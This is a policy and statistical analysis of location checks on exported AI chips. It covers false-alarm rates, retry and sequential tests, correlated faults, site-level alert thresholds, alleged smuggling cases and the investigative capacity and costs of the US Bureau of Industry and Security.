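Three attempts within a minute may be little better than one, because the same congestion affects all three. Abdou suggests that spacing measurements further apart would sample more varied network conditions. The operator of a chip fleet can easily do this, since no user is waiting for the result.

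Tee and Happel measured the effect of a retry on 24 H200 AI chips, using a hardware fingerprint to check each chip's identity rather than its location. They identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time with one run and every time with the better of two. But the 95% interval for two runs goes down to 98.5%, so the test doesn't establish how much the second run helped. They also haven't tested whether a fingerprint stays the same after months of use, a temperature change or a move. If it drifts, a retry a few seconds later will fail too.

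Lasting faults are less of a burden over a year than in a single round if the operator keeps records. In the example with 5,034 false alerts, 5,000 come from chips with lasting faults, which investigators could examine once and mark as explained. After that, only about 34 lawful chips a day would fail all three attempts by chance. The year's total would be about 17,500 first alerts, not much more than the 14,600 expected if all errors were random. If nobody recorded the explanations, the same 5,000 chips would produce 1.8 million alerts over the year.

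Smugglers could exploit an exemption, however. If the operator ignores every slow reply from a chip in Johor because its network sends traffic through Tokyo, the owner could move that chip to Guangzhou without raising an alert. Recording the chip's usual delay to several landmarks and raising an alert when the pattern changes would be safer, as would installing a landmark nearby. The exemptions would also need updating, because networks change their routes and new chips arrive with their own faults.

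### Adding up the evidence

A fixed rule such as three failures out of three treats a chip that failed twice and passed once the same as one that passed every time. A sequential test keeps a running total instead. After each check, the operator updates the odds that the chip is diverted:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{f} & \text{if it failed} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-s}{1-f} & \text{if it passed} \end{cases}$$

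With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a failed check multiplies the odds of diversion by 45 and a passed check divides them by about 10. The order of the results doesn't matter. The table gives the probability of diversion given various results, for two starting rates and assuming independent errors.

| Results so far | 1% of the fleet diverted | 0.1% of the fleet diverted |
|---|---|---|
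| 1 failure | 31% | 4% |
| 1 failure, 1 pass | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2 failures | 95% | 67% |
| 2 failures, 1 pass | 68% | 17% |
| 3 failures | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3 failures, 1 pass | 99% | 90% |

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version of this method in the 1940s. The operator sets an upper and a lower limit on the odds, raises an alert if the odds reach the upper limit, clears the chip if they fall to the lower one, and otherwise checks again. Most chips need only one check, and the doubtful ones get more.

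Retrying only the chips that fail would let the operator run infrequent rounds and still confirm failures quickly. Suppose the operator checks all 5 million chips once a month and retries any that fail up to twice over the following day. In each round, about 100,000 lawful chips would fail the first attempt, 2,000 the second and 40 the third. The result would be about 480 false alerts a year, compared with 14,600 if the same rule were applied daily. If 280,000 chips were diverted a year, each round would also catch about 17,000 of the 23,300 diverted since the last one. The drawback is that discovery would take 27 days on average.

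A plain running total of check results is slow to detect a chip that is diverted after passing many checks. A chip that spends 30 days in its licensed data center collects 30 passes, each of which cuts the estimated odds of diversion tenfold. If smugglers then took it to China, it would need about 18 failures to cancel out those passes, even though they don't show where it is now.

The usual remedy is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which keeps a running score that can't fall below zero. On a logarithmic scale, a failure adds 1.65 points and a pass subtracts 0.99. If the alert level is 4.9, three failures in a row trigger an alert, no matter how many passes came before. Two failures, a pass and two more failures also trigger one, because the pass cancels only part of the earlier score. A rule requiring three failures in a row would not flag that sequence.

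Some evidence from computer security suggests that flexible rules do better. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* compares rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal that a user may be a hacker. In its simulations, a simple waiting-time policy performed better than "m-strike" policies, which count signals. Hackers and chips differ in many ways, and nobody appears to have tried such a policy on location checks.

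Sequential tests are as vulnerable to lasting faults as simpler rules, and they assign a higher probability to the wrong answer. The table above would give a chip with three failures at least a 99% chance of having been diverted. But if smugglers had diverted 5,000 chips and 5,000 lawful chips had lasting routing faults, a chip that kept failing would be about as likely to be lawful as diverted, even after a hundred rounds. To tell the two groups apart, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a new landmark, the path that the messages take or a video inspection.

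### Chips that stop answering

Chips that miss too many checks produce a second stream of alerts, with its own false alarms.

Some lawful chips disappear permanently because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 GPUs. At that rate, a fleet of 5 million would have about 22,500 lawful disappearances a year, more than all the diversions Grunewald forecast for 2026.

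The rate comes from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), a study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. Six replacements in about 1,340 GPU-years is 0.45% a year, but with so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.16% to 0.97%. For the fleet of 5 million, that means between about 8,000 and 49,000 disappearances a year. The rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, but two H100 replacements are too few to show that the newer chips break more often.

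Another small data set fits this range. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 older V100 GPUs, one of which needed replacing. Five processors and two network cards also failed, and any of these failures can cut off a healthy GPU. Another 50 incidents typically needed only a restart.

Failures that take a machine offline temporarily are much more common than permanent ones. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that hardware failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month, and that many of the failures required repair by the vendor. These rates probably include parts other than GPUs, so they aren't comparable to the 0.45%. But a chip awaiting repair could easily miss a week of checks.

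On Delta, A100 servers were available 99.4% of the time and H100 servers 99.3%. Cui and colleagues put the average recovery time at 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s, but single outages lasted 19 and 23 hours. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, mentions a memory error that persisted for 17 days during testing. Such errors can leave a GPU inoperable until someone resets it.

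If 0.7% of 5 million lawful chips are down at any moment, raising an alert after one missed check would produce 35,000 false alerts per round. That estimate may be too high, because a server that isn't accepting new work might still answer a landmark. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight chips per server, that rate would affect 11,500 of the 5 million chips a day, many of them only briefly.

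Waiting for several missed checks removes most of these alerts. The table below assumes daily checks and combines three groups of lawful chips:

- Short outages affect 0.7% of chips at each check, independently from day to day.
- Another 100,000 chips a year go offline for longer because of moves, storage or repairs, with exponentially distributed absences averaging 20 days. Both figures are assumptions.
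- Owners replace 22,500 broken chips and don't report them.

The last two columns assume that every diverted chip goes silent for good.

| Missed checks before an alert | Short outages | Longer absences | Replaced chips | False alerts per year | Precision, 280,000 diversions | Precision, 20,000 diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 million | 98,000 | 22,500 | 12.9 million | 2% | 0.2% |
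| 2 | 89,000 | 93,000 | 22,500 | 205,000 | 58% | 9% |
| 3 | 600 | 88,000 | 22,500 | 111,000 | 72% | 15% |
| 7 | 0 | 72,000 | 22,500 | 95,000 | 75% | 17% |
| 30 | 0 | 23,000 | 22,500 | 45,000 | 86% | 31% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from waiting for the second and third missed checks. Waiting for 30 missed checks instead of three would avoid another 66,000 false alerts a year but give smugglers 27 more days. The replaced chips stay in every row because a broken chip misses every later check. Checking less often wouldn't reduce their number either, since it depends on how many chips break in a year.

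The short-outage figures in the second and third rows are probably too low, because real outages sometimes last more than a day and tend to recur on the same machines. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) describes seven incidents over about 14 months in which GPUs at a German computing center abruptly lost contact with their own servers. All seven happened on three servers. In the five with complete records, the main sign of trouble was that the GPU's monitoring data disappeared. Temperature and power readings often look normal until such a failure, so to a remote observer it could look the same as someone removing a working chip.

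Missed responses can also reveal a diversion before any timing check could. If smugglers remove a chip that has been responding from a data center in Malaysia, its responses stop as soon as they unplug it, perhaps weeks before anyone installs it in China. But a chip that smugglers take straight from a warehouse has never responded, so there is no interruption to detect. To catch it, the program would need a deadline for every exported chip's first response, and lawful buyers with delayed construction projects would miss that deadline too.

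Owners could prevent many false alerts by announcing absences. The later IAPS proposal would require owners to report chips they resell or decommission. A dishonest owner could sell chips and report them as broken. At the Delta rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would report about 45 replacements a year, but that rate is so uncertain that anything from 16 to 97 would look normal.

Requiring the owner to hand in the broken chip would make this harder. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for working chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and owners would have to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours.

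## Counting by server, site and country

The fleet's 5 million chips are in far fewer servers and buildings, and chips in the same building tend to pass or fail together. A single event can raise a thousand alerts, whether false (a cut cable) or true (a stolen truckload). Investigators work on cases, meaning groups of alerts that share a site, an owner or a cause, so they need to know how many cases the alerts represent.

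### One faulty link, eight alerts

An AI server commonly holds eight chips. Suppose that each lawful chip has a 0.1% chance of failing a check, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the eight fails is

$$1-0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

and the chance that all eight fail is $0.001^8$, or 1 in $10^{24}$.

Now suppose that the only source of error is a network link that all eight chips share, and that the link is faulty in 0.1% of checks. Each chip still has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but whenever one fails, they all do. The chance that all eight fail is therefore 0.1%.

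The fleet's 625,000 servers would produce about 5,000 false alerts per round on average, whether errors are independent or caused by links. The alerts would come from about 4,980 servers if errors are independent, but from only 625 if links cause them. The operator can't determine which to expect from the false-alarm rate per chip.

Shared errors also make the total harder to predict. Suppose the fleet has 5,000 sites with 1,000 chips each. With independent errors, nearly every round would produce between 4,850 and 5,150 false alerts. If each fault instead affected every chip at a site, a round would average five faults, and most rounds would produce between 1,000 and 10,000 false alerts.

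Real errors are probably a mixture. Let $m$ be the number of chips per site and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two lawful chips at the same site, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The variance of the number of false alerts grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

which statisticians call the design effect. With 1,000 chips per site, a correlation of only 0.05 multiplies the variance by 51 and the typical deviation from the average by about 7. An operator who saw 6,000 false alerts one day instead of 5,000 would then have little reason to think that anything had changed.

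### A threshold for whole sites

The operator could ignore scattered failures and flag a site only when at least 20 of its 1,000 chips fail in the same round. This rule counts each chip at its recorded site, even if smugglers have moved it. The operator would therefore need a reliable list of where each chip belongs. Providing that list is one use for the central chip registry that IAPS recommends.

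If errors are independent, the chance that a fully lawful site reaches the threshold is

$$\sum_{i=20}^{1000}\binom{1000}{i} f^i(1-f)^{1000-i}$$

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an average site has one failure per round, and the chance of 20 or more failures is about 1 in $10^{19}$. An operator checking 5,000 sites every day would wait trillions of years for the first false flag.

Shared faults change this completely, as the table shows. Every row uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per chip, and the group sizes are assumed.

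| Lawful chips that fail together | Chance that a site is flagged | Sites falsely flagged per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | about 1 in $10^{19}$ | 0 |
| 8 (one server) | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| 100 (one row of servers) | 1% | 50 |
| 1,000 (the whole site) | 0.1% | 5 |

Faults that affect 100 chips cause the most false alerts. Each is large enough to trigger the rule, and there are ten times as many of them as there would be site-wide faults. A faulty server affects only eight chips, so a site reaches the threshold only if three servers are faulty at once.

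Some faults affect more than one site. If 200 sites depended on the same landmark server and that server failed, the rule would flag all 200. The operator should look for a common landmark, internet provider or software update before treating the alerts as 200 separate cases.

The threshold also has to suit the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 2%, an average site has 20 failures per round even if errors are independent, so the rule would flag about 53% of fully lawful sites. With a threshold of 40, it would flag about one such site every five rounds.

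The disadvantage is that small thefts stay below the threshold. With a sensitivity of 90% and independent errors, the rule would flag a site that had lost three servers (24 chips) 96% of the time, but a site that had lost two (16 chips) only 0.5% of the time. Smugglers who knew this could take two servers from each of the 5,000 sites, or 80,000 chips in all, and the rule would flag about 23 sites per round.

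The operator therefore needs a second rule for small groups, such as flagging any chip that keeps failing for several rounds. Chips could also check on each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems at one site confirming that they are together. If 16 chips could no longer reach their 984 neighbors while the rest of the site was working normally, the cause would probably not be a routing problem outside the building. But the 16 might be switched off or broken, and this test would not detect a move of all 1,000 chips together.

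### Known cases against the threshold

The twelve alleged cases on Epoch AI's list range from 6 chips to about 80,000. The table applies the site rule to eight of them. The alert counts assume that every chip was in the tracked fleet and that the check had 90% sensitivity. The last column shows how many sites the smugglers would have needed to keep each loss to 16 chips.

| Case | Chips | Status | Expected alerts | Sites needed to stay at 16 chips each |
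|---|---|---|---|---|
| College student | 6 | Alleged in press reports | 5 | 1 |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | Alleged in press reports | 54 | 4 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | Alleged by US prosecutors | 360 | 25 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal | about 1,600 | 111 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | Alleged in press reports | 4,320 | 300 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | Alleged; its chief executive has pleaded not guilty | 9,000 | 625 |
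| Megaspeed | 50,000 | Alleged; the company denies it | 45,000 | 3,125 |
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | Alleged in an indictment | 72,000 | 5,000 |

If the chips in each case had started at one site, or at several emptied sites in the largest cases, the rule would have caught 11 of the 12 listed cases. It would have missed only the college student's six chips, out of roughly 157,000 in total.

That result is too favorable, because journalists and prosecutors are more likely to discover large schemes. Other records contain many small shipments. C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments worth an average of $268,000 each, which would buy about nine chips, close to one server, at the roughly $30,000 per chip that Chinese universities paid. AEOW/INPACT (2025) identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth only $642,060 in total. On November 30, 2026, the server maker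 Gigabyte said that a server with banned chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). One server would not trigger the rule unless others were missing from the same site.

Chinese buyers may hide small purchases too. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) says that restricted chips often appear inside large orders for many products. Grouping by purchase contract would then mix a few suspicious chips with a lot of ordinary equipment.

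But some recent seizures were well above the threshold. Customs officers in Malaysia seized 72 servers at the capital's airport in June 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). They later intercepted a $12.2 million shipment, according to *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026). It contained 30 servers, according to *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* (Tom's Hardware). If each server held eight chips, the two seizures amounted to 576 and 240 chips.

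Location checks covering only exports would have missed some cases. The Wire China reports that Hao Global first bought 60 circuit boards, each able to connect up to eight H100s, and that the seller's compliance staff were told the chips were for a user in the United States. Such checks would have left out this purchase, which involved up to 480 chips.

The large size of an order also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop the smuggling. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker called William allegedly arranged an order so big that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, yet the list counts all 2,400 chips as allegedly diverted.

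### Precision per chip and per case

The number of cases depends on how the operator groups them. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports a police allegation that two companies fraudulently obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) adds that a company director faces 41 charges. The operator could count this as one alleged scheme, two buyers, 41 transactions, 917 servers or, at eight per server, about 7,300 AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* says only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

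The share of alerts that are true can therefore be very different from the share of cases that are true. If 1% of the fleet is diverted and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, one round of checks produces 45,000 true alerts and 4,950 false ones. The table groups these alerts in four ways, with assumed group sizes. Any group with at least one alert counts as a case.

| Size of each diverted lot | Lawful chips that fail together | True cases | False cases | Precision per chip | Precision per case |
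|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 10 | 4,950 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 10 | about 5 | 90% | 67% |
| 8 | 1 | 6,250 | 4,950 | 90% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 6,250 | about 5 | 90% | 99.9% |

In the first row, nine in ten alerts are true, but an investigator who picked a case at random would almost always find a lawful chip with a bad connection. The site rule would ignore these single failures and still flag all ten diverted lots. In the third row, it would also ignore most of the diverted lots.

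One large false case can also make up most of the alerts. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's auditors initially found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia has since said that the rest were in other warehouses. If so, and if those warehouses were in permitted places, a location check could have raised about 50,000 false alerts.

Adding those 50,000 false alerts to the round above would cut precision per chip from 90% to 45%, but would add only one false case. If the chips did go to China, precision per chip would instead rise to 95%. Counting more alerts would not settle whether they did. Grunewald notes that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers, which is a reason to keep investigating.

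A program that reports its results should publish its precision per chip and per case, along with its rule for grouping alerts into cases. Precision per chip is the share of flagged chips that were smuggled, and precision per case is the share of investigations that find smuggling.

### One average for different countries

Suppose that 4 million of the 5 million chips are in countries where smugglers have diverted 0.1% of the chips, and the other 1 million are in countries where they have diverted 5%. These rates do not describe particular countries. In both groups, sensitivity is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

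| | Chips | Diversion rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk countries | 4 million | 0.1% | 3,600 | 3,996 | 47% |
| Higher-risk countries | 1 million | 5% | 45,000 | 950 | 98% |
| Whole fleet | 5 million | 1.08% | 48,600 | 4,946 | 91% |

The 91% precision is correct for the fleet as a whole but misleading for either group alone. In a lower-risk country, an alert is slightly more likely to be false than true. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, precision would be 4% in lower-risk countries, 70% in higher-risk ones and 33% overall.

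An operator who knew the two rates could use a different alert rule for each group of countries. Suppose a chip in a lower-risk country raised an alert only after failing two attempts in the same round. If errors were independent, this would remove nearly all of the 3,996 false alerts and lose 360 true ones, avoiding about 11 false alerts for each true one lost. In the higher-risk countries, the same rule would lose 4,500 true alerts to avoid about 950 false ones, so a single failure would be the better trigger.

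However, the check may not be equally accurate everywhere. Vietnam borders China, so a check there needs a nearby landmark and a fairly strict limit on reply times. A chip in Norway can be thousands of kilometers from its landmark without any risk of being mistaken for one in China. If the false-alarm rate in the higher-risk countries were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, precision there would fall from 98% to 90%.

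The precision measured in a pilot also depends on where it takes place. In the example, the check would have a precision of 98% in the higher-risk group of countries but only 47% in the others. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, US Senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" and an excellent place to test ways of preventing diversion. It might well be, particularly for measuring how the check performs on local networks, but the precision measured there could overstate the precision in lower-risk countries.

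Smugglers would also adapt. If they learned that the operator required two failures in some countries, they could buy more of their chips there. The operator would therefore have to keep measuring the rates in the lower-risk group, even if that group normally produced few true alerts.

### Why the Malaysian figures are not a diversion rate

The best public evidence that rates differ by country comes from trade routes. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. C4ADS traced its 50 shipments through only Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Smugglers who use these routes probably don't take the same share of chips from every importing country.

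Calculating a rate from the Malaysian mismatch requires the value of the AI chips Malaysia imported. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese trade figures of $4.877 billion for 2024 and $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025. Dividing the $3.2 billion mismatch by their sum gives 28%, but the import figures exclude the last eight months of 2025. The share would be 13% if imports continued at the January–April average, or about 10% if they continued at April's record pace.

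None of these percentages is a reliable diversion rate, even apart from the missing months. Tom's Hardware points out that customs codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops, so both the imports and the mismatch may include other products. The figures are also in dollars, and chips differ in price. Some of the imports may have left Malaysia legally for another permitted country. Customs agencies can also record different partner countries for the same shipment, because one lists the origin and the other the intended destination.

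The mismatch also excludes chips diverted to other destinations. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted chips to Russia through Hong Kong. At least one of these companies says it has obtained such chips from Malaysia.

The mismatch doesn't show that Malaysia's smuggling rate is above average. At about 100,000 chips, it would be roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled chips. Malaysia's rate would be above the average for exported chips only if the country had received less than a fifth of them, and nobody has published a reliable count of how many it received.

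The C4ADS findings are even harder to turn into a rate. Dividing the roughly 450 chips in C4ADS's 50 shipments by the rough estimate of 1.4 million exported Nvidia chips gives 0.03%, about a thousandth of the share that Epoch AI's median would imply. Neither the procurement records nor the shipment data are a random sample. A search of mostly Southeast Asian trade records is also more likely to find routes through that region than through, say, the Persian Gulf.

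Seizures and prosecutions have a similar bias. Malaysia now requires permits to ship US-made AI chips, and its customs officers are looking for the chips, so more seizures there might reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

Random inspections within each country would give a better estimate. If inspectors checked about 60 randomly chosen chips and found none missing, the rule of three would suggest a diversion rate below 5%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 and again find none missing. They would have to draw the chips from many sites, because smugglers take chips in batches, and finding 3,000 chips in place in three buildings would reveal very little about the rest of the country.

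## How many alerts investigators can handle

Inspecting 3,000 randomly chosen chips at scattered sites could take more visits than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes in a year. Its staff completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In an end-use check, an official typically visits a foreign buyer to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. Those checks covered everything BIS controls, not only AI chips. One round of location checks on 5 million chips would produce about 5,000 false alerts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and about 100,000 at 2%.

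### The staff BIS has

Officers posted at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the end-use checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 such officers in 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, so each made about 135 checks that year, or one every two working days. Specialists choose the targets by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand. A senior BIS official quoted in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) compared this to "finding a needle in a haystack".

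Suspected violations go to about 150 criminal investigators. They have an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to BIS's 2026 budget request, though a later page gives 23 cases. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically have 6 to 10 cases.

If the backlog is steady, the number of open cases equals the number finished per year times the years each one takes. The Office of Inspector General puts a typical case at four to five years, which gives

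$$\frac{150 \times 26}{4.5} \approx 870 \text{ cases a year}$$

Results for fiscal 2025 are in the same range, with 65 criminal convictions, 53 administrative actions and 455 warning letters. The estimate is rough because BIS agents play only a supporting role in some of their cases, and BIS has hired more agents since.

Congress has not decided how many more investigators it will fund. Fiscal 2027 began in October, but a stopgap law keeps agencies at their 2026 funding until December 11 (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). BIS's 2026 funding was $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*, so the stopgap funds it at that yearly rate.

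The administration has asked for $450 million. That would pay for 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 40 more officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026). There were already 25 officers abroad, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026).

The House bill matches the request (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*). The House Appropriations Committee approved it by 32 votes to 28 in May (Bloomberg Tax, *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill*, 2026). The Senate bill, which was still a committee draft on November 12, would provide $414.2 million (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*).

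With 290 more agents and the same caseload per agent, BIS would finish about 2,500 cases a year. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would fully close the agency's resource gap. The size of that gap is hard to judge because BIS has not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, also received no analysis supporting the number of positions BIS requests each year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says*.

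### The false-alarm rate that this capacity allows

Let $K$ be the number of false cases that investigators can handle in a year, and $R$ the number of rounds per year. A fleet of $N$ chips with diversion rate $p$ then goes through $N(1-p)R$ checks of lawful chips a year. If every false alert becomes its own case, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{K}{N(1-p)R}$$

Checking 5 million chips weekly, almost all of them lawful, means 260 million checks a year. If investigators can handle 1,000 false alerts a year, the check can wrongly flag a lawful chip at most about 4 times per million checks. The table gives this limit for other schedules and capacities, in false alerts per million checks.

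| Schedule | 200 false cases a year | 1,000 false cases a year | 10,000 false cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Weekly | 0.8 | 4 | 38 |
| Monthly | 3 | 17 | 167 |
| Yearly | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |

Assuming that investigators can handle 1,000 false alerts a year is generous. Following up that many in person would take more than half as many visits as BIS made in 2025, and investigating them fully would take more time than all its agents have. Even the lowest false-alarm rate assumed for the fleet, 0.001% (10 in a million), would produce 2,600 false alerts a year with weekly checks. By the rule of three, showing that a check meets the limit of 4 in a million would take about 780,000 independent trials without a false alarm.

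But the limit applies only if BIS handles every alert separately, which it couldn't do even if the check never made a mistake. At Epoch AI's estimated pace for 2025, smugglers would divert 280,000 chips a year. Making a separate visit to the licensed site of each chip would take about 150 times as many visits as BIS makes a year.

Grouping alerts by site or cause relaxes the limit. If the average false case contains $g$ alerts,

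$$f_{\max} = \frac{g\,K}{N(1-p)R}$$

With weekly checks, if investigators can handle 1,000 false cases a year, the tolerable false-alarm rate rises to 31 in a million when the average false case covers eight alerts, and to 0.38% when it covers 1,000. Investigators could manage a rate of 0.1% if the average false case covered 260 alerts, including repeat alerts from the same chip. For example, if a bad route makes all 1,000 chips at a site fail for five weeks, the 5,000 alerts form one case, provided investigators recognize the common cause.

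Grouping alerts by site does little to reduce the caseload when errors are scattered. Suppose a fleet is spread across 5,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, and each lawful chip has an independent 0.1% chance of failing each week. About 63% of the sites would have at least one false alert each week, so grouping would only reduce 260,000 false alerts a year to 164,000 false cases. Retrying works much better. If an alert required two independent failures, only about 260 false alerts a year would remain. But retrying doesn't remove lasting shared faults, so an operator also needs grouping.

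### A second check before anyone travels

The operator can also send alerts through a cheaper review before anyone investigates them. In the hardest case calculated earlier, 0.1% of the fleet is diverted and the false-alarm rate is 2%, so only 4% of alerts are true. Suppose an independent review confirms 90% of the true alerts and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones.

| | Diverted chips | Lawful chips | Total | Precision |
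|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from one round | 4,500 | 99,900 | 104,400 | 4% |
| Confirmed by one review | 4,050 | 4,995 | 9,045 | 45% |
| Confirmed by another, equally accurate | 3,645 | 250 | 3,895 | 94% |

Each review confirms 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones, which multiplies the odds that a confirmed alert is true by 18. One round of reviews raises precision from 4% to 45% but misses 450 diversions. That round requires 104,400 reviews, 57 times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in 2025.

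The number of people needed depends heavily on how long each review takes. At 15 minutes each, 104,400 reviews would occupy about 15 people for a year. At an hour each, they would occupy 58 people, and at a full day each, 464, about three times the number of criminal investigators BIS had in 2025.

The calculation also assumes that the review does not repeat the first check's mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the false alerts came from outdated records of where chips belong, and the reviewer consulted the same records. The reviewer would uphold all 19,980 of those alerts and 5% of the other false alerts, so precision would reach only 14%.

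Avellar and Grunewald describe several methods that could be used to review an alert. The cheapest is probably to trace the chip through purchase orders, bills of lading and warehouse logs. They think language models could do much of this tracing, but they rate the method's effectiveness as "Low" because smugglers can forge documents.

A video walkthrough, which they rate "Medium", is harder to fake. The auditor tells an employee where to carry the camera and which rack to open, and might ask the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live. The main danger is AI-generated video, so the instructions have to be unpredictable. They rate on-site inspection "High". They suggest screening by serial number and then, because serial numbers can be forged too, having the powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically. None of these ratings comes with a measured error rate.

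One walkthrough can cover every alert at a site. If the 104,400 alerts came from 5,000 sites, the reviewers would need 5,000 walkthroughs, each covering about 21 chips.

### Who would do the reviews

Exporters know their customers and hold the sales records, so they could explain many alerts quickly. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, describes such an arrangement, in which companies would keep the location data and notify the government only of credible evidence. But the same page quotes the White House adviser David Sacks saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable, and an exporter that did so would dismiss alerts that should be investigated.

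Independent auditors would have less reason to protect a sale, though they might still want to please whoever pays them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit such auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Accreditation would let enforcement grow without many more government staff.

BIS has legal powers that the others lack, such as the power to impose civil penalties on foreign resellers. Its staff would be best used on alerts that survive a review. They could also audit reviewers by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the alerts each one dismissed. In the example above, 0.5% of the alerts dismissed by a careful reviewer would concern diverted chips, compared with 4.3% for a reviewer who dismissed everything. A sample of 100 dismissed alerts would therefore turn up about four diverted chips on average from the careless reviewer, and usually none or one from the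 careful reviewer.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

Let $P$ be the chance that a case is true, $B$ the benefit of confirming a true one, and $C$ the cost of investigating. A false case may also impose a cost $H$ on a lawful owner, who has to open racks and answer questions. Investigating is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected costs:

$$P\,B > C + (1-P)\,H$$

Solving for $P$ gives the lowest precision at which an investigation pays:

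$$P > \frac{C+H}{B+H}$$

If the burden on lawful owners is negligible, this is just $C/B$.

BIS's budget gives a rough cost for a full investigation. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support specialists at nearly $152 million. Sheppard Mullin says the same sum also covers the new officers abroad. Either way, an agent costs roughly $500,000 a year, probably including some one-time hiring and equipment costs. An agent who handles 26 cases at a time, each lasting four and a half years, finishes about six a year, so each case costs about $90,000.

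The benefit is much harder to value, so the next table uses the price of the chips, about $30,000 each, as a stand-in. The costs of the three cheaper steps are assumptions. Each cell gives the lowest precision that justifies the step, ignoring the burden on lawful owners.

| Step and cost | One chip | One server (8 chips) | One site (1,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records check, $100 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.0003% |
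| Video walkthrough, $1,000 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.003% |
| On-site visit, $10,000 | 33% | 4% | 0.03% |
| Full investigation, $90,000 | never | 38% | 0.3% |

At a precision of 4%, an alert for a single chip justifies a walkthrough but not a visit. For a server, a visit is borderline. If the visit also cost a lawful owner $5,000, the precision needed to justify it would rise from 4.2% to 6.1%, and the visit would no longer be worthwhile. When 1,000 chips stop responding at once, even a small chance of theft justifies a full investigation.

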